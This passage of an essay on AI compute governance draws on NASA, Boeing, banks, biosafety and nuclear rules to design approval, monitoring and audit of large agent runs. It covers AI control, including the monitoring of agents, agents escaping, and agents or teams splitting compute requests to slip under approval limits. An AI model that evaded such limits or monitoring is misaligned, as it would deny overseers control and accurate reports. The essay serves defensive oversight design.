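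The reviewers were overruled, but this was still a great improvement on 1986 and 2003. Griffin, who had the authority to accept the risk, heard the objection directly from the reviewers and publicly took responsibility for going ahead. O'Connor, who had deferred to the program in 2003, now refused to endorse a launch it wanted. Memories of Columbia may explain this better than the reporting structure does. The schedule still affected the outcome, because Griffin had to worry about it even though the reviewers didn't.

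NASA's technical authority still exists, but its position is not secure. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, the agency's outside safety panel said the authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, standards that apply equally to every program, adequate resources, and continued support from leaders. NASA reported that the panel counted technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Budget cuts are reducing NASA's workforce to its smallest size since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A reviewer who keeps every formal power can still become ineffective if the engineers who could check a contractor's claims have left.

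### Boeing employees working for the regulator

Thiokol's staff at least had a different employer from the NASA managers who wanted to launch. Many reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes led to the lawsuit against Boeing's directors, worked for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing still pays and manages them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

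The case for this arrangement is much like the research team's case for approving its own compute. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA did, and the FAA had too few staff to check everything itself.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 on the MAX. It found that in 2015, one of the employees acting for the FAA had asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. A single faulty sensor did set it off in both crashes. Several of these employees also knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.

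The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among these employees in November 2016, when certification work was at its height. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "potential undue pressure", and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. This doesn't show that pressure caused anyone to withhold a particular fact. Some may have thought that the pilot's slow reaction was unimportant, or that reporting it was someone else's job. But if many reviewers are afraid to report pressure, managers can't learn much from a lack of complaints.

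Working for the regulator did not always protect reviewers either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected to the specialists' conclusions. Similarly, an outside firm that hopes to renew its contract with an AI company could overrule its own reviewer if the company objects.

A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for this work and to assign them advisers from the agency. It also banned interference with them. Boeing reorganised the unit so that ordinary business managers had less control over its members. But in 2024, an expert panel created by the same law found that members could still face retaliation, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to furlough first. A company can therefore change who reviewers report to while still letting someone who wants the product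 finished set their pay.

### Risk officers at banks

NASA and Boeing are single organisations, so it's hard to separate the effect of a reporting line from everything else about them. Bank researchers can at least compare many firms. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied around 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management, using measures such as whether it had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced its risk committee was.

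Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had less "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how badly a bank's shares did on the worst 5 percent of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This score combines several kinds of influence, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line directly in a few hundred US banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis, though mostly this meant smaller losses. More familiar features of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance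 or associated with worse results.

Neither study can establish that the risk officer's position caused the difference. A cautious bank might give its risk officer a high salary and access to the board, and also make safer loans for unrelated reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge this possibility and try to reduce it with statistical controls, but no control can fully capture a bank's culture. The scores predate the crisis, which rules out the possibility that banks strengthened risk management because they were already losing money in it. Few risk officers in the study by Aebi and colleagues reported directly to the board, so the result may depend on a fairly small number of banks. Both studies mostly measure outcomes for the banks and their shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

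Some evidence points the other way. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large banks and found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later did so much damage. They suggest that the officers saw their job as maximising returns for a given level of risk, and that traders felt less need to be careful once somebody else was responsible for risk. Creating the position alone could therefore make things worse. The two more encouraging studies concern the officer's standing, so an AI company should not expect the same benefit from a new job title.

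### Biosafety committees

Biology laboratories instead put outsiders on the body that approves experiments, and many experiments can't begin without its approval. Under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), an institution that receives NIH money for genetic engineering research must have an institutional biosafety committee with at least five members. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and represent the interests of the surrounding community. Members can't review projects they are taking part in or have a direct financial interest in.

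One of the NIH rules fits compute escalations unusually well. A laboratory needs the committee's approval before growing more than 10 litres of a genetically modified organism, even for some organisms that are exempt from the guidelines in smaller amounts. A leak from the larger volume would release more of the same organism. The AI companies' public rules have no clear equivalent.

Reviewing an experiment before it starts also helps the reviewer, because a refusal then disappoints only one research group. Stopping an experiment already under way wastes money and upsets everyone depending on the results, as calling off a launch the night before would have at NASA. A compute reviewer would similarly find it much easier to ask for better monitoring before the company has promised customers a release date.

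However, the committees have often been disappointing. In 2004, the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for their meeting minutes. It reported that many provided no useful records and that some hardly seemed to meet. The institution appoints all the members, including the outsiders, and it usually wants the grant money the research brings in. The outside members are often volunteers who may know little about the work and have to rely on the scientists in the room. The guidelines also don't bind a private laboratory that takes no NIH money, unless another funder or a local government requires it to comply.

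Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to publish the committees' minutes, which should at least show when a committee doesn't meet or never asks for changes. An AI company would not want to publish details of its training runs, but it could give unedited minutes to its board and an outside auditor. There seems to be little evidence on whether outside members prevent accidents. Their clearest advantage for an AI company is that they don't work there, so the research lead can't affect their promotion.

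### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None of them is known to have had the power to block a run, so the case doesn't show what happens when a reviewer refuses compute. But a reviewer with that power would depend on the same employer and have many of the same worries.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company told him verbally, without details, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave no other reason. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor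 its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had complained about too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied that Balesni had leaked intellectual property, which Balesni denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter said that Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

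OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. They declined to give more details because they generally keep employment matters private.

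Either account could be true, or a mixture of the two. A company protecting its models from theft can't let employees decide what to share, even with a trusted evaluator, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence against former staff. But rules on sensitive information can be so broad that anyone who works closely with outsiders will eventually break one, which gives managers a pretext for removing a critic. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers and that current employees stayed silent, but those commentators had not seen the evidence.

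OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo (2024) reported that the company had dismissed two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team. Aschenbrenner later said that a memo to the board about weak security was a major reason. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to his dismissal.

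No public evidence appears to have settled the 2026 dispute since October. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which would partly address Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But assessors still need employees who will tell them where to look. If staff believe three people lost their jobs for speaking to assessors, they may say less, even if that belief is wrong.

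An independent decision-maker could have helped both sides. If a committee of outside directors had examined the evidence before the dismissals took effect, the researchers would have had a hearing, and OpenAI could have cited a finding by people with less reason to protect its managers.

### What protects a reviewer

Independent funding is probably the easiest protection to provide. The board could set the review team's budget each year, so that no project pays for its own review, and the budget should include compute. Testing the research team's agents on 200 GPUs for a week would take 33,600 GPU-hours and cost about $100,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. That is a third of one percent of the cost of the $30 million run, but reviewers would still depend on the research team if they had to ask it for the GPUs. NASA's safety staff were often at a similar disadvantage, because they had to argue with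 people who had more information and better tools for analysing it.

The length of a reviewer's term is harder to get right. The director of the Navy's reactor program serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast most of the people who might resent a refusal. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year, which a spokesperson said balances continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI also changed the head of its preparedness team twice in less than a year without publicly announcing either change. Rotation makes reviewers less likely to become too friendly with one team, but a reviewer who expects to be back in a research group next year may have to work for someone whose request they refused. A fixed term of four or five years, with removal only for misconduct or poor performance,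 would be a reasonable compromise.

Appointment and pay can undo the benefits of a long term. A head of research who chooses the reviewer can pick somebody who rarely refuses, so directors could choose the reviewer instead, from candidates whom executives and security staff suggest. Directors would also need to approve the reviewer's salary and bonus, and neither should depend on release dates. Stock is harder to deal with, because most senior staff at AI companies own some and a delayed model could reduce its value. Paying reviewers mostly in cash would help.

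The bank studies give some reason to have the reviewer report to the board rather than the chief executive. Directors meet too rarely to supervise anyone closely, so the chief executive could handle ordinary administration while a board committee controlled the reviewer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

These protections could also make a bad reviewer almost impossible to dismiss, and that reviewer might refuse every ambitious run or be wrong about the technology. The company can reduce this danger by protecting the reviewer's job more strongly than any particular refusal. A named senior person could overrule the reviewer, as Griffin did in 2006, but would have to give written reasons and could not punish the reviewer. If a run could seriously harm people outside the company, that person should probably not be the executive who wants it.

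A reviewer's route to the board has to work without the cooperation of the managers in between. Mulloy thought the matter was closed, so he didn't pass on Thiokol's objection, and a research executive who had just persuaded a reviewer to approve 20,000 GPUs would probably think the same. The system that records compute requests could automatically notify a director of every refusal, including any that the reviewer later withdrew. The reviewer should also meet the directors regularly without executives present. If they meet only when something has gone wrong, asking for a meeting amounts to accusing the chief executive, and a reviewer with a small doubt about a monitoring plan is unlikely to ask.

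## How approval can be divided by size, risk and speed

Even a well-protected reviewer can't read every compute request, so a company has to decide which requests go to whom. If research teams handle ordinary requests and send unusual ones higher, a team with a deadline may call almost any request ordinary, even one for ten times its usual compute.

The American nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under one rule, a power plant's operator can make a change without prior approval unless it meets any of eight criteria. Under another, which covers the government's own nuclear sites, the rank of the approving official depends on the hazard. Both rules are useful models of how to put the limits of someone's authority in writing, though it isn't clear that either prevents more accidents than a single approver would.

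### When a nuclear plant can decide for itself

A nuclear plant's licence depends on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and works out what would happen in various accidents. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator change the plant or its procedures, or run an experiment that the report doesn't describe, without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend the licence. This freedom doesn't extend to changes that affect the technical specifications in the licence. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the online text of the regulation, the operator also needs an amendment first if the change would:

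- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the report
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a different type of accident from any in the report
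- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the report's method of evaluating safety

A change needs permission if it meets any one criterion, so an operator can't make up for a new type of accident by making an old one rarer. Price doesn't matter, so a cheap change to a safety system needs permission even though an expensive replacement part may not.

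An operator that goes ahead without an amendment must write down why it didn't need one. It must also send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. The NRC can therefore catch a wrong decision, but perhaps not until long after the operator has made the change.

The rule's main weakness is that operators apply its criteria to their own plans. Southern California Edison used the rule to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. KPBS reported that the plant stopped operating in January 2012 after a minor radiation leak, and that hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators were damaged. The NRC later blamed vibration caused by changes to the generators' design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. Edison never restarted the plant.

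Congress and public interest groups questioned why Edison had not asked for permission, which led the NRC's Office of the Inspector General to produce *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). The inspector general found that NRC inspectors had missed a chance to notice the design changes in 2009. A full licence review might also have missed the vibration, as the generators' designers did, but it would have given a second group of engineers a reason to look before installation.

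A research lead who fills in a form about their own request is in much the same position as Edison. A company can reduce the problem by having the quota software measure the request's size and security answer the questions about access.

The NRC may soon give operators more freedom. In July 2026, it proposed letting them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal would also let them change some evaluation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for validating the new ones. The comment period ended on August 31, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule.

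The proposal would relax the criterion that best fits JPMorgan's failure in 2012, when a new in-house model halved a trading office's measured risk overnight. A good validation programme could reasonably replace the regulator's approval, but JPMorgan's own model reviewers missed the error. An AI company should probably treat any change in how it counts GPU-hours as a reason to send a request to a higher level of approval.

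### Matching the approver's rank to the hazard

The Energy Department owns nuclear sites that contractors mostly run. Before a hazardous facility starts up, or restarts after certain kinds of interruption, a team carries out a readiness review of its staff, procedures and equipment. An official then decides whether work can begin.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) set the approving official's rank according to both the activity and the facility's hazard category. An accident at a Category 1 facility could do significant harm outside the site, one at a Category 2 facility could do significant harm across the site, and one at a Category 3 facility would have only local effects. For example, only the head of the responsible program office could approve the restart of a Category 1 facility that had been shut down for more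 than 12 months. For a Category 3 facility, the department could delegate that decision as far down as a senior official at the contractor.

The department replaced this order in August 2026. The new one, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), omits Category 3 and makes the approver depend mainly on the activity. These are some of its rules for facilities on the department's sites:

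| Activity | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| First start of a reactor | The Secretary of Energy or a designee |
| First start of a newly built facility other than a reactor | The department official who approves its safety documents, or a designee |
| Restart after the department ordered a shutdown for safety reasons | The same official or a designee |
| Restart after more than 24 months | A senior contractor official |
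| Restart after a major modification | A senior contractor official |

The new order lets people closer to the work make some decisions. In 2024, a department official still had to approve a restart after a substantial modification in Category 1 or 2. An AI company's rule could drift the same way if executives can rewrite it whenever approvals become inconvenient, which is a reason to let the board set the approval levels.

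The rule for restarting work after a safety shutdown would be especially useful for compute. Under the 2024 order, an official of similar rank to the one who had ordered the shutdown had to approve the restart, unless the department chose someone more senior. Under the same rule at an AI company, a research manager could not restart a run that the chief executive had paused.

A readiness review also gives the approver more information than a yes or no. Reviewers separate problems the contractor must fix before starting from those that can wait if there is a plan to fix them. Anyone on the review team who disagrees with its conclusion can put a minority opinion in the final report. A security engineer could use this option to object to a compute request without having to persuade the other reviewers.

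These reviews are slow, however. The usual schedule allows a week each for reading documents, for interviews and observation on site, and for writing the report. The contractor should also give 90 days' notice of the review. That schedule might suit the largest training run a company has ever attempted, but the review alone would take as long as the research team's three-week run.

### Five tests for a compute request

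The nuclear criteria suggest several reasons a compute request could go to a higher level. Running ten times as many agents could make a known kind of accident about ten times as frequent. A more capable model could cause a kind of accident that nobody has considered, and new access could make any accident worse. Weaker monitoring is similar to a fault in safety equipment.

Approval rules should include a separate test for how hard the harm would be to undo. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for making AI companies' decisions easier to check, argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand.

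| Test | What would send the request higher | The 20,000-GPU request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Much more compute than the team has recently used | Ten times as much |
| Model | A more capable model, or one with less testing | No change if the agents run on the same model |
| Access | New tools, networks or credentials, or new power to start jobs | Security has to check the plan |
| Monitoring | A smaller share of the agents' activity under watch | Yes, unless the plan includes about 2 million more GPU-hours |
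| Reversal | Possible harm that the company could not undo | Depends mainly on whether the agents could reach outside systems |

Only the first test is about compute itself, so the others matter for small requests too. A 200-GPU run with new internet access should get a security review, while a 3,000-GPU run in a sealed environment might need only an executive's agreement to the extra cost.

### The 20,000-GPU request under a single approver

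If the research team decided alone, it could start the same day, but nobody would represent the customers or other researchers who would lose 18,000 GPUs. A security officer would probably insist on proper monitoring but couldn't judge whether a smaller run would be enough. An executive could weigh the experiment against the lost sales and decide by evening, but might rely on the team's own summary. Directors would have less reason to favour the run, but if they met only quarterly, the request would typically wait longer than the run would last.

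### A tiered rule

The rule below is an illustration, with invented limits. It divides the decision according to what each group can judge.

| Who | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Research team | Whether an ordinary run is worth doing, after a colleague checks the plan | Up to 1.5 million GPU-hours in any four weeks, if none of the other four tests applies |
| Security | Whether the plan meets conditions agreed in advance | Any run with a change in model, access or monitoring, and every run above the team's limit |
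| Executives | Whether the run is worth the compute it takes from others | Every run above the team's limit, and smaller runs that could do irreversible harm |
| Board committee | Whether to allow an exception to the board's ceiling | More than 5 million GPU-hours in any four weeks for a project whose agents use an unreleased model |

The team's existing work easily fits within its limit. Running 2,000 GPUs continuously for four weeks uses 1,344,000 GPU-hours, so the team could continue without approval from outside the team.

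The new request for 10,080,000 GPU-hours goes to security first. Suppose security refuses it because the plan leaves out the extra monitoring, and the team adds 2,016,000 GPU-hours to cover that. The total rises to about 12.1 million GPU-hours and the price rises from about $30 million to about $36 million, so the executives see a more accurate cost.

If the agents run on a well-tested public model, the executives can approve the request themselves. If the model is unreleased, the request is over the ceiling and also needs the board committee's approval. Two requests of the same size can therefore need different approvers because one involves a less familiar risk.

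The executives could also grant part of the request while the committee considers the rest. For example, 5,000 GPUs for a week would use 840,000 GPU-hours, not counting monitoring. If security had cleared the plan, the team could start quickly and the committee would soon have early results. But a promising first week could make the full run feel inevitable, so the committee should see the plan before the first stage starts and set conditions for moving to the next one.

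If several groups share the decision, each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Credit Suisse had several committees and two risk teams, and they still let Archegos exceed its limits. A company would need one executive who answers for the whole decision, including whether the separate reviews covered everything.

### Ten small requests

If the company applied the limit of 1.5 million GPU-hours to each request instead of to the team's total, the research team could submit ten requests for 1,008,000 GPU-hours each and start all the runs on the same day. Every request would be under the limit, but together the runs would use 20,000 GPUs for three weeks.

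The team might not be trying to cheat. Researchers often divide a project into separate experiments, and ten people could each file a request without anyone adding up the total. Agents could do the same if each asked for a little compute.

Adding up all use over the previous four weeks solves the simplest version of the problem. The first request passes, but the second would bring the total to 2,016,000 GPU-hours, so it goes to security and the executives. If the team instead ran the ten experiments one after another, it would never use more than 2,000 GPUs at once and could stay within its limit. That seems right, because running them in sequence doesn't increase the number of agents that people have to watch at a time.

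The company should count a model's training compute from the start of the run, because the danger from a finished model depends partly on the total compute that went into it. A team using 1.5 million GPU-hours every four weeks could put 19.5 million into one model over a year without exceeding the four-week limit.

A project could also spread its requests across several teams. The linked job log that Dean and Larsen propose would help, because the company could count every job in a chain against the original request. Two teams that had informally agreed to run halves of the same experiment would be harder to spot. Someone outside both teams would need the authority to treat their requests as one.

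A test based only on past use would also let a team greatly increase its compute in steps. If each request could be 50% larger than the last, the sixth would be more than eleven times the original amount. The nuclear rule may have a similar weakness. It treats changes that the operator has already made under the rule as part of the safety report, so each minimal increase in a series might look acceptable compared with the one before. An AI company could avoid this by comparing requests with the team's use on a fixed date and moving that date only after a proper review.

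### Limits that go out of date

Fixed limits can quickly become too strict or too loose. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year. If the research team's ordinary use grew fourfold a year, it would pass the limit of 1.5 million GPU-hours within about a month. Within a year it would reach 5.4 million GPU-hours every four weeks, above the board's ceiling.

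A fixed limit on GPU-hours could send too many harmless requests to executives, who would probably start approving them without much thought. It could also miss a dangerous request, because better algorithms would let a team do more with the same number of GPU-hours.

Setting each team's limit as a share of the company's total compute would keep the number of requests manageable. The ceiling for unreleased models should stay fixed until the board has reviewed it, because owning more chips doesn't reduce the harm that escaped agents can do to outsiders.

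The board could review the ceiling every quarter. If it missed a review, the old ceiling would stay in force. Unlike an automatic increase, this would give everyone a reason to complain to the directors, because more requests would reach the committee.

### Two hundred requests a week

Suppose teams send 200 compute requests a week to a central office and each takes 45 minutes to review. Reviewing them would take 150 hours, or almost four people working 40 hours a week on nothing else. In practice the office would need more staff, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers with no spare time can't clear a backlog.

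Under the tiered rule, teams might decide 180 of the 200 requests themselves. Reviewers could then spend the same 150 hours on the other 20, or seven and a half hours on each, which is enough time to examine the job logs and perhaps test the agents' environment. The company could instead review those 20 in 15 hours and save the cost of the other 135 hours, but the second check would then be hardly better than before.

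AI could read requests faster than people, add up GPU-hours across teams, compare a plan with the logs and detect that half the cluster has no monitoring. When approval depends on only a few well-defined facts, software may be more reliable than a tired person.

Judging whether the plan is good is harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch did not test them on compute requests, so the bias may be weaker there. But if an agent drafts a request and a copy of the same model reviews it, the reviewer is likely to find the reasoning persuasive because it resembles its own, whether or not it is sound.

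The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an AI judge that opened finished work in real software and decided whether a client would accept it, but its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges are still necessary. One job in the paper was to design a bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have been badly misled, much like an executive who reads only a polished summary of a compute request.

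An AI reviewer would be safest if it could refuse a request or send it to a person but could not approve anything beyond a team's existing limit. The reviewer should also be a different model from the one that wrote the request, ideally from another developer.

Staff could check some of the AI's decisions. If it cleared 180 of the 200 requests, they could review the other 20 and a random tenth of those it cleared. At 45 minutes each, those 38 reviews would take 28.5 hours. But if one of the cleared requests were dangerous, the sample would have only a one-in-ten chance of including it. Random checks can show how often the AI makes mistakes over several months, but they are a poor way to stop a particular dangerous run.

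### Expiry dates, emergencies and silence

An approval should end when its purpose ends. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every AI agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. They point out that an agent stores its instructions but not the reason for them, so it can keep running long after the person who started it has moved on. In a 2026 survey they cite, 82 percent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in operation, while just a fifth had a set procedure for shutting down old ones. They advise treating these figures as rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

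For the 20,000-GPU run, approval could end after three weeks or when the team had used its approved GPU-hours, whichever came first. If the experiment finished early, the unused hours would lapse so that the team couldn't spend a large reserve of approved compute on something nobody had reviewed. A request for an extension should describe what the agents have done so far, or people will renew the approval out of habit.

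Sometimes a company can't wait for the normal process. Suppose an intruder gets into its network at two in the morning and the security team needs 3,000 GPUs to search the logs. Two people on call could approve the increase for 24 hours, which would use 72,000 GPU-hours and cost about $216,000. Someone else would have to approve any extension. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar limit on emergency stops, which only an independent body could extend.

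An emergency route will attract requests that aren't emergencies. A release date should not qualify as an emergency, because it is usually known months ahead. The company could also count how often each team uses the route and review any team that uses it repeatedly.

If nobody answers an ordinary request, the team should stay within its existing limit. This follows the security principle of fail-safe defaults, but it also lets a reviewer block a request by ignoring it. To prevent that, the company could require an answer within two working days and automatically send late requests to the next level, keeping the existing limit in place until someone there decides.

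Refusing by default is dangerous when the request is for compute to monitor agents that are already running. If the monitors need another 500 GPUs and the approver is asleep, a refusal leaves part of the run unmonitored. The system should automatically give the monitors those GPUs from a reserve, and pause some of the agents if the reserve runs out. OpenAI's rule is also to pause by default when it can't clear a security alert in time.

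### Named owners and two clocks

Approvers will make mistakes under any rule, so the company needs a way to find them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by recording each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. It would also name any decision-maker who overrode a warning. Staff would later add what happened.

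They want an individual named because a committee can leave no one clearly responsible. But they warn that too much personal exposure encourages people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing to operate on very sick patients. They would therefore judge the decision on the information available at the time, even if it turned out badly.

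The paper also proposes that, for each new generation of frontier AI, companies publish how long they took to build the system, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a predefined review. If building keeps getting faster and checking doesn't, a company may be starting new work before anyone has dealt with the problems in its earlier work. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this "review debt".

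The same comparison applies to the research team's runs. Suppose the team starts a new three-week run as soon as the last one ends, and one group of reviewers needs five weeks to examine each run. By the end of the tenth run, the reviewers would have more than 20 weeks of work left. An approver considering the eleventh request would know very little about what the agents had done over the past several months.

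These numbers can't establish that a run is safe because, as the paper acknowledges, a review's length doesn't determine its quality. A company could also start the first clock late or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. The paper proposes that an independent supervisor keep the clocks, but until one exists, companies would measure themselves.

That supervisor could block the start of any training run above a stated compute threshold, and the chief executive could not dismiss the person who held this power. An AI company would have to agree to the arrangement by contract, and the stops would take effect only once enough companies had signed. The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

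### What internal audit could check

Internal audit can examine compute approvals without taking part in them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit at an AI company. A model-level audit examines what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. A system-level audit covers access controls, logs and monitoring, and a governance-level audit covers who makes decisions and how they handle warnings.

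Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. Governance-level audits cost less and stay valid longer, because reporting lines change less often than models. A check on compute approvals would mostly need the second and third levels. For the 20,000-GPU run, auditors could compare the logs with the approved plan and check whether security's conditions were in force on the first day.

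An annual audit would miss a lot. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. They also consider quarterly and continuous audits, though more frequent audits create more friction for development and safety teams. A company could automate the simplest check, whether each job has a valid approval, and have people examine a few large requests every quarter.

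Auditors would need access to valuable secrets, including logs and code. In-house staff reduce the risk of a leak but may be less independent. One compromise is for an in-house chief audit executive to bring in outside specialists for particular questions, with stricter controls on the most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier research questioning how independent an audit team could be in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Even auditors who report to the board are company employees, and the founders may have chosen many of the directors.

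### Compute disclosures

Outsiders could check the overall pattern through verified compute allocation disclosures. These are regular reports on how a company divides its compute, which a third-party auditor would confirm. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents them as a first step towards slowing frontier AI. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not advance capabilities.

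The auditor would have to confirm that the compute it could see matched the report, and that the company had no compute elsewhere. The second task may be harder, because a company could rent chips through another firm or use a competitor's public model for its own research. Lifland argues that even a rule requiring approval before training runs needs this kind of check, because a company could otherwise train without approval on hidden chips.

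Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might gradually learn to describe capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could cut the error to about 6 percent. At a company with a million GPUs, a 6 percent error across all of them could still put 60,000 in the wrong category, enough for three runs the size of the research team's request.

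The reports could improve behaviour inside the company anyway. Dean and Larsen propose publishing them through channels where false statements carry penalties, eventually including financial disclosures. A chief executive who had to vouch for the figures would want to know how the GPUs had been used, and so would the board. However, the logging, classification and audits would cost money, which smaller developers would probably find hardest to afford.

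Lifland also gives a reason not to rely only on approval of large runs. If a company delays its big training runs but keeps improving its algorithms through smaller experiments, the improvements build up, and capabilities could jump when somebody finally approves a large run. Lifland has only medium confidence in the overall case for disclosures, but the tiered rule above would allow this. A hundred research teams could together use 150 million GPU-hours every four weeks without an executive's approval, if each stayed within the 1.5 million limit. The board would have to cap research compute across the whole company as well as for individual projects.
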